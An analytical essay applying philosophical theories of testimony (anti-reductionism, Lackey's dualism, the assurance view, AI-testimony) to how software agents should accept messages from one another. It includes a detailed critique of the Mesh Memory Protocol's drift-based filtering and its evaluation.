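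Few hearers, if any, bring nothing to a report. In *Doxastic Justification and Testimonial Beliefs*, Smith (2023) calls a person's whole stock of beliefs, memories of experiences and summaries of them "the background". Smith argues that its influence on how people form beliefs from testimony is a strong reason to modify or reject anti-reductionism. Anti-reductionists can also use the background, since it supplies defeaters in many cases where trust looks foolish.

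The notebook case is harder to explain away because the reader's background helps so little. Lackey points out that the reader has no reason to think that the text really is English, or that it isn't ironic. Some anti-reductionists answer that they would believe the notebook, and that refusing to believe people without cause is also a vice. Green offers a parallel from perception. A man suddenly finds himself in a strange place and sees objects through what looks like a window. For all he knows, it is a screen showing a magnified picture of something far away. Green asks why the reader may not believe the notebook if this man may believe what he sees without first ruling that out.

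The parallel will persuade only people who would trust the window, and someone who had just arrived in such a place might well hesitate. A better reply is that Lackey's case combines two doubts. The first, whether the text is English, is a doubt about understanding it, and Burge's principle covers only messages that the hearer seems to understand. But even if the reader somehow learned that the aliens write English, the second doubt would remain, because the notebook could be a diary or a novel. Believing it would still seem rash.

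Unlike this reader, the knowledge-base agent receives the message in a standard format with labelled fields, so it does not have to work out what language the message is in or whether it is a story. But the agent knows as little about the sender's reliability as the reader knows about the aliens'.

Another objection, adapted from Laurence BonJour's argument about clairvoyance, is that anti-reductionism is an unstable middle position. Suppose one hearer has strong evidence that the report is false, another has strong evidence that the speaker is unreliable, and a third has no evidence either way about the speaker. Anti-reductionists agree that the first two should not believe the report, so the critic asks why the third should. Green answers with the law of fraud. A victim who ignored evidence of the fraud cannot show "justified reliance" on what the fraudster said, but a victim who merely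 lacked evidence of the fraudster's honesty can. Lawyers can therefore work with the distinction, but they have a motive that philosophers lack, which is to stop swindlers from escaping by blaming the people who trusted them.

### Staying alert to defeaters

A hearer can lack defeaters because she never notices any. Sanford Goldberg describes Polyanna, who thinks so well of people that it never occurs to her that they might be lying or mistaken. She believes something Erika tells her, and there is no reason to doubt it, but she would have believed it just as readily if there had been. The presumptive right alone makes her belief justified. Goldberg thinks no adequate theory should allow this, and Fricker's charge of gullibility is much the same objection.

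Goldberg and David Henderson (2006) reply that an anti-reductionist can also require hearers to be alert. The hearer must be disposed to notice defeaters, if there are any, and respond to them. According to Herbert (2025), in *Testimonial monitoring and the redundancy challenge*, Goldberg thinks people do this by continually and unconsciously comparing what they hear with what they already believe. When they detect a conflict, they may start to think about it, and may then reject the report or give up an old belief. In later work, Goldberg allows other people to do some of this monitoring. For example, parents keep bad informants away from a young child, so the child's belief can amount to knowledge partly because of what happens in the parents' minds.

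The anti-reductionist may now have conceded the dispute, because Fricker sets almost the same condition. She requires that hearers would notice signs of untrustworthiness if there were any. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that, at first glance, she and her two critics disagree only about whether such a view should be called "anti-reductionism".

The dispute between reductionists and anti-reductionists who require hearers to be alert is more than verbal, but perhaps not much more. If a hearer is good at detecting false reports, her lack of suspicion is evidence that a report is true. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 80% of a speaker's reports are true, and that the hearer becomes suspicious of half of the false ones and none of the true ones. Of the reports that don't make her suspicious, 0.80 / (0.80 + 0.10), or about 89%, are true. A reductionist can count that rise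 as a positive reason to believe. If the hearer instead detects only one false report in twenty, the figure rises to just under 81%, so her alertness gives her very little evidence and very little protection against false reports. Alertness good enough to answer the charge of gullibility therefore also partly meets the reductionist's demand for positive reasons. The two sides still disagree about whether the hearer must have grounds for thinking that her alertness is reliable, as a strict reductionist holds, or whether it need only be reliable, as Goldberg and Henderson hold.

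Herbert argues that monitoring speakers may be unnecessary if the aim is merely to be reliable. Someone who wants mostly red marbles can draw blindfolded from a jar of 90 red and 10 blue. Herbert thinks speakers are honest at a similarly high rate, because liars risk resentment and a bad reputation, and because most people would feel ashamed to lie. If so, a hearer who trusts everybody is already reliable, and Herbert concludes that those who require monitoring must defend it on some other basis. But honest speakers are sometimes mistaken, so a high rate of honesty doesn't guarantee a high rate of truth. Hearers also have reason to monitor when believing even one false statement would do serious harm.

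Herbert also distinguishes outward monitoring, of things like the speaker's voice and manner, from inward monitoring, of whether a report fits what the hearer already believes. The audit message has no voice or manner to observe, but the compliance agent can still compare the message with its intake log. If the knowledge-base agent holds nothing yet about customer data, it has nothing to compare the message with, and it would accept a figure of ninety per cent as readily as two per cent. The bare presumptive right allows both agents to believe the message. If alertness is also required, the knowledge-base agent probably falls short, even though it has no defeater, unless another part of the system monitors reports for it, as parents do for a child.

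### Mixed views

Croce (2022), in *On testimonial knowledge and its functions*, discusses a dilemma that explains why some philosophers want a compromise. If hearers always need evidence that does not come from testimony, knowledge from testimony is too hard to get, and the tourist who asks a passer-by for directions doesn't have it. If they never need such evidence, it is too easy, and a court could simply take a witness's word. (Croce himself thinks that both traditional theories can escape the dilemma.)

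**Lackey's dualism**, set out in *Learning from Words* (2008), requires the speaker to be a reliable reporter and the hearer to have some positive reasons that don't rest on testimony. These reasons can be much weaker than a reductionist would like. They need only make it not irrational to rely on the speaker, because the speaker's reliability supplies the rest of the justification. The reader of the notebook has no such reasons and so should not believe it, though a young child might have enough to believe what they are told.

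The speaker's part concerns what she states, not what she believes. Lackey imagines a creationist teacher who teaches evolution accurately from textbooks without believing in it. Lackey argues that the pupils can learn something from these lessons that the teacher does not know.

On Lackey's view, the compliance agent may believe the auditor's count of the sample if the auditor is reliable. The knowledge-base agent may have weak reasons too, such as that the message is well formed and came through the team's own channel. If those are enough, whether its belief is justified depends only on the auditor's reliability, which the agent can't observe. Two newcomers could then have the same evidence but only one a justified belief, just because its auditor is more reliable. This makes dualism more useful to whoever chooses the auditor than to the agent reading the message. It also leaves open how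 weak a hearer's reasons can be before they no longer protect against gullibility.

**Faulkner** holds a mixed view. He thinks that a hearer needs reasons for accepting what a speaker says, because the speaker may have a motive to deceive. Once the hearer has properly accepted the report, the belief can rest on the speaker's own evidence as well as on those reasons. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains this sort of inheritance with an example from David Owens, in which a person proves a theorem and tells a friend that it is true, and the friend's belief then rests on the proof even though the friend has never seen it.

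The idea that a hearer inherits a speaker's evidence can face a problem when there are several speakers. Suppose one detective has excellent evidence that Steph alone stole the curry from a restaurant, and another has excellent evidence that Seth alone did. Each tells the owner only that there was exactly one thief. The owner seems justified in believing this, yet the evidence inherited from the two detectives conflicts.

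On Faulkner's view, the compliance agent's belief is only as good as the auditor's inspection. Past recounts entitle the agent to accept the count, and the records the auditor read then support its belief. The knowledge-base agent lacks reasons to accept the message, so it cannot draw on that inspection.

**John Greco** holds that whether a hearer needs evidence depends on what the exchange does for a community. Some exchanges bring in new information, as when a detective questions an uncooperative witness or a recruiter asks an applicant about previous jobs. The hearer is then a gatekeeper and needs evidence that the speaker is telling the truth. Other exchanges pass on what the community already knows, as when a teacher tells a class that France is in Europe or a parent tells a child that there is milk in the fridge. The hearer may then believe the speaker without such evidence.

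This fits the knowledge-base agent well. When it records a fact that the whole team will consult, it acts as a gatekeeper and should have reasons for accepting the fact. Another agent that looks the fact up later can take it on trust. Croce's main objection is that Greco doesn't explain where a community ends. The applicant's old colleagues already know about the previous job, so the recruiter is a gatekeeper for the company but not for society at large. The same problem arises with the auditor's message, which looks like information already circulating in the community if the community is the whole team, but comes from outside if the community is the knowledge base and its readers.

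**A stakes-sensitive view**, put forward in the journal *Episteme*, makes the requirement depend on how much the hearer could lose. Default trust is enough when the stakes are low, but the hearer needs positive reasons when they are high. This fits the standard examples well, since a tourist who gets bad directions loses a few minutes, while a court that believes a lying witness may imprison an innocent person.

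Higher stakes don't make a report less likely to be true, yet on this view two hearers could receive the same message with the same evidence and only the one with less to lose would be justified in believing it. Anyone who finds that strange can hold instead that both are justified in believing the report, but that only the one with less to lose may act on it without checking. Both views lead to the same decision about whether to release the product or hold it back.

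The compliance agent's stakes are high, so it needs reasons to accept each claim. It has them for the count of the sample but not for the promised deletion. The knowledge-base agent appears to have little at stake when it files the figure, but other agents may later rely on the entry for purposes it can't foresee. A stakes-sensitive rule for a shared store would have to count those agents' losses as well as the filing agent's. How large a loss justifies the effort of checking can be calculated.

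### One right for the whole message

The presumptive right covers whatever the speaker presents as true. If it justifies the knowledge-base agent in believing that two per cent of the records lack consent, it equally justifies the agent in believing that the auditor read 500 records and that the data team will delete the faulty ones by Friday, because the same speaker asserted all three. So the right by itself gives a receiver no reason to accept some fields of a message and leave out others.

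An anti-reductionist can accept only part of a message, but only if there is a defeater for the rest. A scan showing consent for every record is evidence against the issue field but not against the sample size. If the data team has missed its last four deadlines, that is a reason to doubt that the deletion will happen by Friday, but not to doubt the count. Evidence that the auditor makes things up would count against every field. A low role weight concerns relevance rather than truth, so it is not a defeater.

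## Acceptance by field and role: the Mesh Memory Protocol

Philosophers on both sides would need a reason that bears on truth to believe one part of the audit message and not another. Hongwei Xu divides messages for a different reason, which is that they usually mix things the receiver needs with things it doesn't. He argues that a receiver that can only accept or reject a whole message will either store the useless parts or lose the useful ones. He made this case in two papers in April 2026. The fusion paper explains how a receiver combines a message with its own memory, and the protocol paper describes the wider system.

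In an example from Xu, a coding assistant notices that its user has been working for eight hours, is exhausted and is making simple mistakes. A fitness agent can use the exhaustion as a reason to suggest exercise, but it has no use for the details of the code. Xu argues that existing systems turn the whole message into a single vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and compare that with the receiver's memory. The exhaustion and the code then produce a single score, so the receiver can't tell which part caused it.

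A single score also lets in paraphrases. In Xu's deployment, agents kept storing reworded versions of one message that added no new knowledge. He therefore wants a receiver to reject messages that are too familiar as well as those that are too foreign, and to do so on arrival. Many agent memory systems store whatever comes in and search it for relevant material later, whereas an agent on Xu's protocol filters first, so its memory already suits its job after a restart. A new agent joins by stating its own role weights, and no central program decides what matters to whom.

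### Seven fields and their drift

The sender writes each message under seven fixed fields. Five appear in the audit example, and the other two are motivation (reasons and incentives) and mood (emotion). The audit agent might enter "avoid a privacy complaint" under motivation and "calm" under mood. All agents use the same seven fields so that they can compare messages. If the sender has nothing to put in a field, it enters "neutral".

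Software turns the text of each field into a vector. The receiver takes the vectors it has stored for the same field and averages them into a comparison vector, in which recent memories and memories similar to the new field count for more. Cosine similarity measures how nearly two vectors point the same way, with 1 for the same direction and 0 for unrelated ones. The drift of a field is

drift = 1 − cosine similarity (comparison vector, incoming vector).

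An agent whose memory is full of consent problems will find little drift in another report of missing consent. The receiver then averages the seven drifts using its role weights:

total drift = sum of (role weight × drift) / sum of role weights.

Xu sorts messages into four outcomes, applying the tests in this order.

| Outcome | Test | What the receiver does |
| --- | --- | --- |
| redundant | every field has a drift below 0.10 | discards the message as already known |
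| aligned | total drift is at most 0.25 | accepts it fully |
| guarded | total drift is at most 0.50 | accepts it but gives it less influence |
| rejected | total drift is above 0.50 | discards everything except the mood |

The *Mesh Memory Protocol (MMP) Specification* (Xu, 2026) requires a receiver to pass any mood other than "neutral" to its own application, even when it rejects the message. Xu makes this exception because Xu thinks emotional state matters to agents in every line of work.

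The sender's reputation plays almost no part in whether a receiver accepts a message. The protocol measures how close two agents' internal states are, but a receiver evaluates each message separately from that, so it can accept one from a peer with which it has nothing in common. Xu intends this, because new agents would otherwise have trouble learning from each other. The fusion formulas also include a sender confidence, but it is set at 0.95 when a language model filled in the fields and 0.80 when a keyword program did, regardless of how often the sender has been right.

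### One message, two receivers

Suppose the audit message produces the same seven drifts for the compliance agent and the knowledge-base agent. In practice their memories would differ, but holding the drifts equal isolates the effect of the role weights. Most of the message is familiar to both agents, and only the promised deletion is new. The weights are those Xu publishes for a legal agent and a knowledge agent.

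| Field | Drift | Legal weight | Weight × drift | Knowledge weight | Weight × drift |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| focus | 0.15 | 2.0 | 0.300 | 2.0 | 0.300 |
| issue | 0.20 | 2.0 | 0.400 | 1.5 | 0.300 |
| intent | 0.20 | 1.5 | 0.300 | 1.5 | 0.300 |
| motivation | 0.20 | 1.0 | 0.200 | 1.0 | 0.200 |
| commitment | 0.70 | 2.0 | 1.400 | 0.5 | 0.350 |
| perspective | 0.15 | 1.5 | 0.225 | 1.5 | 0.225 |
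| mood | 0.10 | 0.5 | 0.050 | 0.3 | 0.030 |
| Sum | | 10.5 | 2.875 | 8.3 | 1.705 |

The compliance agent's total drift is 2.875 / 10.5 = 0.274, so the message is guarded. The knowledge-base agent's total drift is 1.705 / 8.3 = 0.205, so the message is aligned.

The knowledge-base agent accepts the whole message without reserve, while the compliance agent, which gives commitments the most weight, is more wary of a new one. This is surprising, because the weights alone suggest that the compliance agent would take up the promise eagerly and the knowledge-base agent would leave it out. It happens because each field's weight multiplies that field's distance from what the receiver already holds, so unfamiliar content counts more heavily against the message when it appears in a high-weight field.

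Xu gives legal agents a high weight for commitment because obligations are essential to their work. But the weight makes an agent more cautious about new obligations, which are the ones it most needs to learn about, so in these cases it defeats its purpose. Some caution about new promises may suit a compliance agent, and a guarded message is still accepted, but Xu doesn't defend the weights as a form of caution.

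The result also depends on which of Xu's documents a programmer follows. SYM.BOT's *19. Configuration*, a page of the specification published by Xu's company, has the same weights and thresholds but adds the age of the message:

total drift = 0.7 × field drift + 0.3 × (1 − e^(−age / freshness window)).

Field drift here is the weighted average described earlier, and the freshness window is 24 hours for both legal and knowledge agents. A new message has no age penalty, so the compliance agent's score falls from 0.274 to 0.192 and both agents accept the message fully. If the compliance agent had been offline and received the same message a little over five hours late, its response would be guarded again. The knowledge-base agent's response would become guarded after a delay of about ten and a half hours.

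### The total decides about the whole message

Xu presents the protocol as a way for agents to accept messages field by field, but the thresholds for acceptance apply to the total. Xu says as much when he writes that the aggregate "determines the CMB's overall fate". (CMB stands for cognitive memory block, his term for a message in seven fields.)

This can let in a field unrelated to the receiver's memory. If the commitment field's drift were 1.0 instead of 0.70, the compliance agent's total would rise to 0.331, which is still guarded, and the knowledge-base agent's to 0.223, which is still aligned. Neither agent would reject this message, however unfamiliar the commitment, as long as the other six fields stayed familiar.

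Judging a message by its total can also lose a useful field. Suppose the issue field closely matches what the compliance agent has been watching for, with a drift of 0.05, but the other six fields are unfamiliar, with a drift of 0.70 each. The total is 0.576, so the agent rejects the message. It keeps only the auditor's mood and discards the warning about missing consents. Xu designed the protocol to prevent this loss.

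Xu's specification describes a message with a relevant mood and an irrelevant focus as "partially accepted". The acceptance is partial only in that the receiver, after deciding to accept the message, mixes each incoming field with its memory to a different degree. The version of the software that Xu uses by default mixes them by weighted average, and neither paper gives a drift at which that version drops one field from an accepted message.

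A programmer could apply the thresholds to each field separately. With a limit of 0.50, both agents would keep six fields of the audit message and drop the promise. This would be true acceptance by field, but the compliance agent would lose the promise entirely. The role would also make no difference unless each role had its own limits.

### Two comparison vectors

The protocol paper builds the comparison vector from stored memories only. In the fusion paper, Xu also includes the incoming field in the average. The incoming field is weighted by sender confidence, and each stored memory is weighted by role weight × similarity × freshness × confidence. A memory that has nothing in common with the incoming field has a similarity of 0, so its weight is 0. If all the memories are like that, the average contains only the incoming field, so the field is compared with itself and its drift is zero.

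The simplest case shows how much the two definitions differ. Suppose the receiver has one stored memory, which is perfectly fresh and has the same confidence as the sender, and the role weight is 1.0.

| Similarity of the new field to the stored one | Drift in the fusion paper | Drift in the protocol paper |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 0.69 | 0.05 | 0.31 |
| 0.50 | 0.06 | 0.50 |
| 0.10 | 0.005 | 0.90 |
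| 0 | 0.00 | undefined, since all the weights are zero |

With more memories, the fusion paper's drifts get larger in the middle of the similarity range, but they still fall to zero as similarity approaches zero. A field completely new to the receiver gets the same score as one it has stored word for word. If all seven fields were completely new, the receiver would discard the message as redundant.

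The thresholds suit only the fusion paper's definition of drift. The 0.69 in the table is the similarity Xu reports for paraphrases with the text encoder he recommends. He set the redundancy limit at 0.10 because paraphrases came out below it, as they do under that definition. Under the protocol paper's definition, a paraphrase of the single stored memory has a drift of 0.31 and so counts as new content, but that paper keeps the same limit.

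The role weight also has a different effect in each paper. In the protocol paper, the weights of all the memories for a given field contain the same role weight, which cancels when the software scales the weights to add up to one, so it affects only the later total. In the fusion paper it doesn't cancel, so a high role weight pulls the average towards old memories and increases the drift of anything unfamiliar.

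These differences make Xu's logs hard to interpret. When one knowledge agent first connected to an unfamiliar peer, it accepted five messages with total drifts between 0.002 and 0.116. Xu takes these low drifts to mean that the content was highly relevant. Under the fusion paper's definition, they could equally mean that the agent already had the content or had nothing like it.

sym-bot, the account that publishes the code, shows another log in which a music app received a message from a coding session. No field had a drift above 0.09, so the message was redundant by the published test, but the software marked it aligned and the app went on to choose a song to fit its mood. The log may come from an older version, since Xu added the redundancy test to the specification only on 2 April 2026.

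### The learned gate

Xu also trained a small neural network to do the mixing. It receives the seven incoming vectors, a summary of related memories, the freshness of the message and the sender confidence, and it produces a gate value g between 0 and 1 for each field. The new vector for a field, before the software rescales it to length one, is

g × incoming vector + (1 − g) × learned blend,

where the learned blend is computed from the incoming field and the stored ones together. A gate near 1 keeps the field much as it came, and a gate near 0 leaves everything to the blend. Role weights are not among the inputs, so the network has to pick up the receiver's role indirectly, mostly from what is in its memory. A separate part of the network classifies the whole message as aligned, guarded or rejected, which means that the neural version also makes one decision for all seven fields.

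The average gate values over the test messages were 0.497 for mood, 0.295 for focus, 0.239 for issue, 0.121 for commitment, 0.113 for motivation, 0.066 for intent and 0.056 for perspective. Xu calls this his key result, because mood came first "without being told". The protocol paper likewise describes mood as the field that training discovered "without supervision".

But the training favoured mood. A training loss is a penalty that a network learns to reduce, and one term of Xu's loss penalises the network, on accepted messages, unless the gate for mood is at least 0.1 higher than the average of the other six gates. Xu discloses this term in the fusion paper. He also names training with and without it as a key experiment, but reports no results from such an experiment.

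His reading still has some support, because the final gap between mood and the average of the other six fields is about 0.35, far more than the penalty requires, and the penalty doesn't put those six in any order. But the extra gap is more likely to come from the training stories, which are mostly about tiredness, stress and energy, than from any general truth about messages. One of the labelling rules counts a coding agent's message as useful to a fitness agent if it mentions stress or low energy. A network trained on contract disputes might well have ranked commitment first.

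The average gates also don't show that receivers with different jobs select different fields. Xu illustrates field-level selection with the tired programmer's message to the fitness agent, but the seven gates he gives for it match the overall averages after rounding. He describes the fatigue in the issue field, with a gate of 0.24, as accepted, and the coding session in the focus field, with a gate of 0.30, as partly replaced by the agent's own context. But by these numbers, the network kept more of the coding session than of the fatigue.

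### What the receiver stores

After accepting a message, the receiver is supposed to rewrite it from its own point of view and store that version instead of the original. Xu calls this version a remix. When a coding assistant reported that a user was tired and frustrated, a fitness app stored an entry about three hours without movement and recommended a stretch, while a music app stored an entry about choosing calm music. Each entry has a pointer to the message it came from.

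How much a stored entry influences later comparisons depends on what happens to it. In the fusion paper, a new observation has a weight of 1.0. This rises to 1.5 when a peer remixes the entry, to 2.0 when a human acts on it, and to 3.0 when a human has acted on it and at least two agents have remixed it. After 30 days without a remix, the weight drops to 0.5. Only agents with a special status can record that a human has acted, which stops an ordinary agent from promoting its own claims. These weights are the closest the protocol comes to a record of credibility, though an agent may remix a claim because it is useful, without evidence that it is true.

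An agent that rewrites a peer's message can end up recording a report as a fact. The fitness app's entry describes the user's exhaustion as "confirmed by coding agent mood signal". The app's own data showed only that the user hadn't moved for three hours, so the entry treats another agent's report as confirmation. The knowledge-base agent could make the same mistake by filing "audit confirmed two per cent missing consent" when it has only the auditor's message.

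### Tests on model-written stories

For training and testing, Xu used 273 short stories written by language models. Each contains four to ten timed messages from different agents. In one, a programmer makes more and more errors, skips songs, sits still for two and a half hours, takes a break and then solves the problem in five minutes. Xu paired each message with every other agent as a possible receiver, which gave 237,120 samples.

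Rules then labelled each pair, partly at random. For example, a coding agent's message about stress had a 0.7 probability of being useful to a fitness agent, while any message from a coding agent had a 0.2 probability of being useful to a knowledge agent. A useful message was labelled aligned if it was fresh and guarded if it was stale. A message that wasn't useful was labelled rejected in 70% of cases and guarded in the other 30%. Because of this randomness, no method could get every label right.

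Xu tested four methods on 48,640 samples from 54 stories that he had kept out of the training.

| Method | Correct labels |
| --- | --- |
| One vector for the whole message | 66.8% |
| One vector, with older messages counted as less relevant | 68.4% |
| Seven fields with role weights, no neural network | 73.1% |
| Seven fields with the neural network | 78.7% |

Splitting the message into fields raised accuracy by 4.7 percentage points over the better single-vector method, and the neural network added another 5.6. These gains are real but start from a low base. About 67% of the samples were labelled guarded, so a program that always answered "guarded" would do about as well as the single-vector method. Even the neural network classified only 57.8% of the aligned messages correctly.

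The 78.7% comes from the end of training, after 50 passes through the data, but an operator following Xu's stated rule would get the version from after the first pass. The rule is to keep the version with the best F1 score, which measures how well the network separates accepted messages from rejected ones. The first-pass version got 72.8% of the three-way labels right, slightly less than the method with no network.

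Xu acknowledges that the test measures agreement with his labelling rules and that nobody has compared the results with human judgements of relevance. The labels also don't depend on whether a message is true. A false message about stress would count as equally useful to the fitness agent, so the 78.7% figure is not evidence that the network can distinguish true reports from false ones.

### The deployment and the captured message

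The protocol is also used daily at SYM.BOT, a company that Xu founded and runs alone. The company develops the software and funded the work on the protocol paper. The code is open source, so other people can test it, but the reports of how well it works come from someone with a stake in its success.

Xu describes one job in detail. Three copies of the model Claude Opus 4.7, with separate roles for generating, reviewing and checking compliance, produced training stories in 14 batches and kept 2,998 of 3,833. Two of the copies restarted partway through with no conversation history and resumed work from their stored memories and a short update from the group. That is some evidence for storing filtered memories. But Xu says the job produced no clean case of an agent accepting one field and refusing another. In the one candidate, badly formed data appeared to have been caught, but the cause turned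 out to be a fault in another tool, and he leaves it out.

Xu's evidence for field-level acceptance in practice is therefore a single message from a test on 20 April 2026. An agent with a marketing role sent it to an agent with a technical role, which evaluated it with the neural version of the software. The drift was above 0.84 in all six fields other than mood, and the total was 0.6131. The software recorded the message as aligned, although anything above 0.50 is rejected under the published thresholds. Six drifts that high would also give a weighted average above 0.6 for every role in Xu's table of weights.

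Xu says that the gate let in the new content, and that the example shows acceptance doesn't depend on drift alone. This fits how the network works, because its classifier doesn't have to follow the thresholds. But then the thresholds don't describe what the neural version accepts, and predicting its decisions would require the trained network.

The gate values don't support his explanation well either. They were between 0.0003 and 0.0009 for the six content fields and 0.1785 for mood. With gates this close to zero, almost nothing of the incoming vectors went directly into the stored ones. The six values are also nearly equal, so they aren't evidence that the receiver picked out the useful fields and suppressed the rest.

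The text of the stored entry still looks like the sender's. Its perspective field is "cmo-win", the sender's role. Xu also writes that the plug-in keeps the full message intact in the receiver's memory, which is hard to reconcile with his rule that a receiver stores only its own rewriting. In this example the filtering seems to have changed the numbers but not the text, which is what a language model will read when it looks up the entry. If the knowledge-base agent stored the audit message this way, the next reader would still see the promised deletion, whatever weight the agent's role gives to commitments.

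### Admission by permission and by circumstances

*Collaborative Memory* (Rezazadeh, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses permissions to control what an agent can read, rather than similarity to what the agent already has. It is designed for teams whose users share agents but have different permissions. The system represents these permissions as graphs that link users, agents and resources, and updates the graphs as people gain or lose access. With this design, the knowledge-base agent could read the auditor's figure if and only if it had permission to see customer dataset v3.

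Permission doesn't establish that a memory is relevant or true. *Governed Collaborative Memory as Artificial Selection in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) similarly notes that rules about who may read or write a memory don't determine which memories a team should adopt. Scores based only on content have the opposite weakness. *MAP-Graph* (2026) points out that they can't show where a record came from or whether somebody has marked one of its sources as untrusted. Xu's drift is mostly a score of this kind, although his pointers would let another program look up the source.

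A system that combined several kinds of rule would have trouble satisfying them all. *GateMem* (2026) is a benchmark of 91 long episodes in which agents must be useful to several people, respect access limits and forget information on request. In its tests, these three aims were consistently in tension.

In *MemCo* (Liao, Liu and colleagues, 2026), agents use shared experience when it fits their current situation. The shared records are mostly procedures with conditions attached, such as cleaning an object before putting it away. An agent excludes a record if its conditions contradict what the agent observes, or if the record calls for an action that isn't available. It ranks the rest by how well they match the current state, the stage of the task and the goal. Agents completed fewer simulated household tasks when cosine similarity replaced this matching. Xu's agents do a different job, but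 the result is a reason to doubt that similarity is a good general measure of usefulness.

Liao and colleagues also require evidence before a record enters the shared memory. They count the episodes that support and contradict the record, then calculate the Wilson lower bound, a cautious estimate of its success rate that stays low when there are few episodes. The bound must reach 0.35, so one success with no failures (0.27) isn't enough, but two successes with no failures (0.43) are. Compared with using the plain success rate, this rule cut the shared memory from 736 records to 426 and raised task success by 2.27 percentage points in familiar layouts and 1.43 in new ones.

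This works because an agent that follows a bad procedure soon finds out. The knowledge-base agent would get no such feedback from storing a wrong figure about customer data, so it would have to arrange a recount. It would still benefit from attaching conditions to a record. If the auditor's figure were stored with a condition tied to version 3 of the dataset, the agent would know to set the figure aside when the team moved to version 4. Xu's drift might hardly change, because "customer dataset v3" and "customer dataset v4" probably have very similar vectors.

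## Whether software agents meet the conditions for default trust

Filtering messages by relevance alone doesn't establish whether their senders deserve to be believed. Reid thought that people may trust one another by default because of human nature, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarizes in his account as three dispositions: people tend to tell the truth, they tend to believe what others tell them, and they have some sense of when not to trust a speaker. Language models aren't human, so anyone who wants to extend default trust to them has to find out whether they behave in the same ways. Recent experiments bear on all three dispositions, though several used small or older models.

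Many philosophers hold that only a person can give testimony. They would object, regardless of any experimental results, that a right to believe testimony doesn't cover the audit agent's message.

### Vouching for a claim

The assurance view gives a clear reason for excluding machines. On this view, a speaker who tells somebody something vouches for it, and this assurance is at least part of what justifies the hearer's belief. Moran (2005), in *Getting told and being believed*, distinguishes believing a speaker from believing a statement, and argues that telling offers the hearer a different kind of reason from ordinary evidence. Hinchman (2005), in *Telling as Inviting to Trust*, describes the speaker as taking on part of the hearer's responsibility.

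Hinchman's definition of telling is demanding. For a speaker to tell a hearer that P, the hearer must recognise that the speaker, in asserting P, intends:

1. that the hearer gain a reason to believe P;
2. that the hearer recognise this intention; and
3. that the hearer gain the reason as a direct result of recognising it.

Supporters of the assurance view argue that an assurance can't be evidence. A fingerprint is evidence that somebody was there, whether or not they meant to leave it. An assurance must be deliberate, and it counts in favour of a claim only because the speaker intended it to.

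If they are right, and if language models have no intentions, the audit agent can't vouch for its figure. Its message could still be evidence about the dataset, as a sounding smoke alarm is evidence of fire. But a receiver would then need some idea of how reliable the agent is, which is roughly what reductionists have always required.

The assurance view has trouble even with people. In one of Lackey's cases, Evelyn overhears a friend telling somebody else that the ice cream shop is open. She and the intended hearer know the friend equally well and are equally good at judging reports. The friend assured only the intended hearer, yet it is hard to see why that person's belief should be better justified than Evelyn's. The definition also requires the hearer to recognise intentions about other people's mental states. Children usually can't do this until they are five or six, although they seem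 to learn from their parents much earlier.

Agents in a team are often in Evelyn's position. For example, the audit agent might address its message to the compliance agent, while the knowledge-base agent reads a copy in a shared log. Neither reader learns anything from the address line about the number of missing consents. So even if the audit agent could give assurances, they would add little to what a receiver can learn from the message and the sender's record.

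### A new concept or a human model

Freiman (2024), in *AI-Testimony, Conversational AIs, and Our Anthropocentric Theory of Testimony*, finds three assumptions behind the exclusion of machines as testifiers. Philosophers assume that a testifier must intend to testify, must be assessable as a rational and responsible agent, and must be something people can trust and not merely rely on. Annette Baier's work on trust supports the last assumption, since a machine can disappoint people but cannot betray them as a friend can. Fricker, whose definition of testimony is otherwise broad, calls automated station announcements "fake testimony", but she thinks a traveller who discovers that the voice is automated does not lose her basis for believing the announcement.

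Freiman agrees that machines lack these human characteristics, and proposes a separate concept, AI-testimony. A person gains knowledge by AI-testimony when:

- a conversational AI produces an output that states a proposition, or from which somebody can infer one;
- an AI generated the output and an algorithm delivered it, with no other human directly involved;
- the person experiences it much as they would experience testimony from a human; and
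- the proposition is true.

He holds the people and institutions behind the system responsible for its output, but acknowledges that it can be hard to say which of them is to blame.

This definition doesn't help the two receivers of the audit message because it requires a human hearer, and it is unclear whether a program experiences a message at all. Bell (2026) criticizes the definition more generally in *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays*, a master's thesis at Virginia Tech. Suppose a student asks several language models for an essay on the collapse of the Soviet Union and hands one in as her own. Her professor sees that a machine wrote it but still learns something about Soviet media. It seems that Freiman's definition should cover this case, but it may not, because the student chose the essay. Bell also points out that a new concept doesn't tell anyone when to rely on such outputs.

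Bell recommends treating an AI system as if it were a human testifier in order to answer a particular question, without claiming that it is one. He adapts the philosopher Mary Hesse's conditions for a good analogy. The person and the machine must have similar observable properties, those properties must explain the feature of interest in the person, and there must be no known difference that would prevent them from explaining it in the machine.

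The choice between two rival experts meets these conditions. A good track record is a reason to prefer one human expert over another because it is evidence of how likely she is to be right, and a program's track record is evidence of the same kind. Magnus (2025) is less optimistic. In *On trusting chatbots*, he surveys how people decide whether to believe more familiar sources and argues that chatbots pose a new challenge.

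Bell's method also helps a receiver identify which arguments about human testimony can be reused. Hume's and Fricker's appeals to experience apply to software with little change. Reid's argument doesn't, because he derives honesty from human nature, and Bell lists sincerity among the human properties that AI systems lack. Burge's argument has a similar problem, because he infers from an intelligible message that its source has beliefs and intentions. In *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents*, Marchal, Chan and colleagues (2026) note that scholars still dispute whether AI systems have justified beliefs or communicative intentions, and they prefer to judge such systems by what they do. They add that a system can produce justified outputs without understanding truth if it tracks truth reliably. A defender of default trust between agents therefore has to show that language models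 track truth reliably.

### Whether senders tell the truth

A sender's accuracy depends on the model it runs and the question it gets. *Epistemic Context Learning* reports tests of models working without peers. On graduate-level science questions, Gemini 3 Pro got 90% right, GPT-5.2 got 87.5% and Qwen 3-30B got 72.5%. Two small models, Qwen 2.5-3B and Llama 3.2-3B, each got 51.4% of mathematics problems right before any extra training, but on programming problems Qwen 2.5-3B got 66.2% and Llama 3.2-3B got 23.0%.

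Newer models would score higher, but a receiver still can't say how far to trust language models in general, because two senders that seem equally reliable on one subject may differ widely in reliability on the next. Fricker made the same objection to averaging over all human testimony.

Reid thought that people naturally say what they believe, so a false report is usually either a lie or an honest mistake. A model that doesn't know an answer may present a guess as fact, which doesn't fit this account. The model may not be trying to deceive anyone, but it isn't reporting something it has found out either. A short structured message carries no hesitation or change of tone, so "two per cent of records lack consent" reads the same whether the sender counted or guessed.

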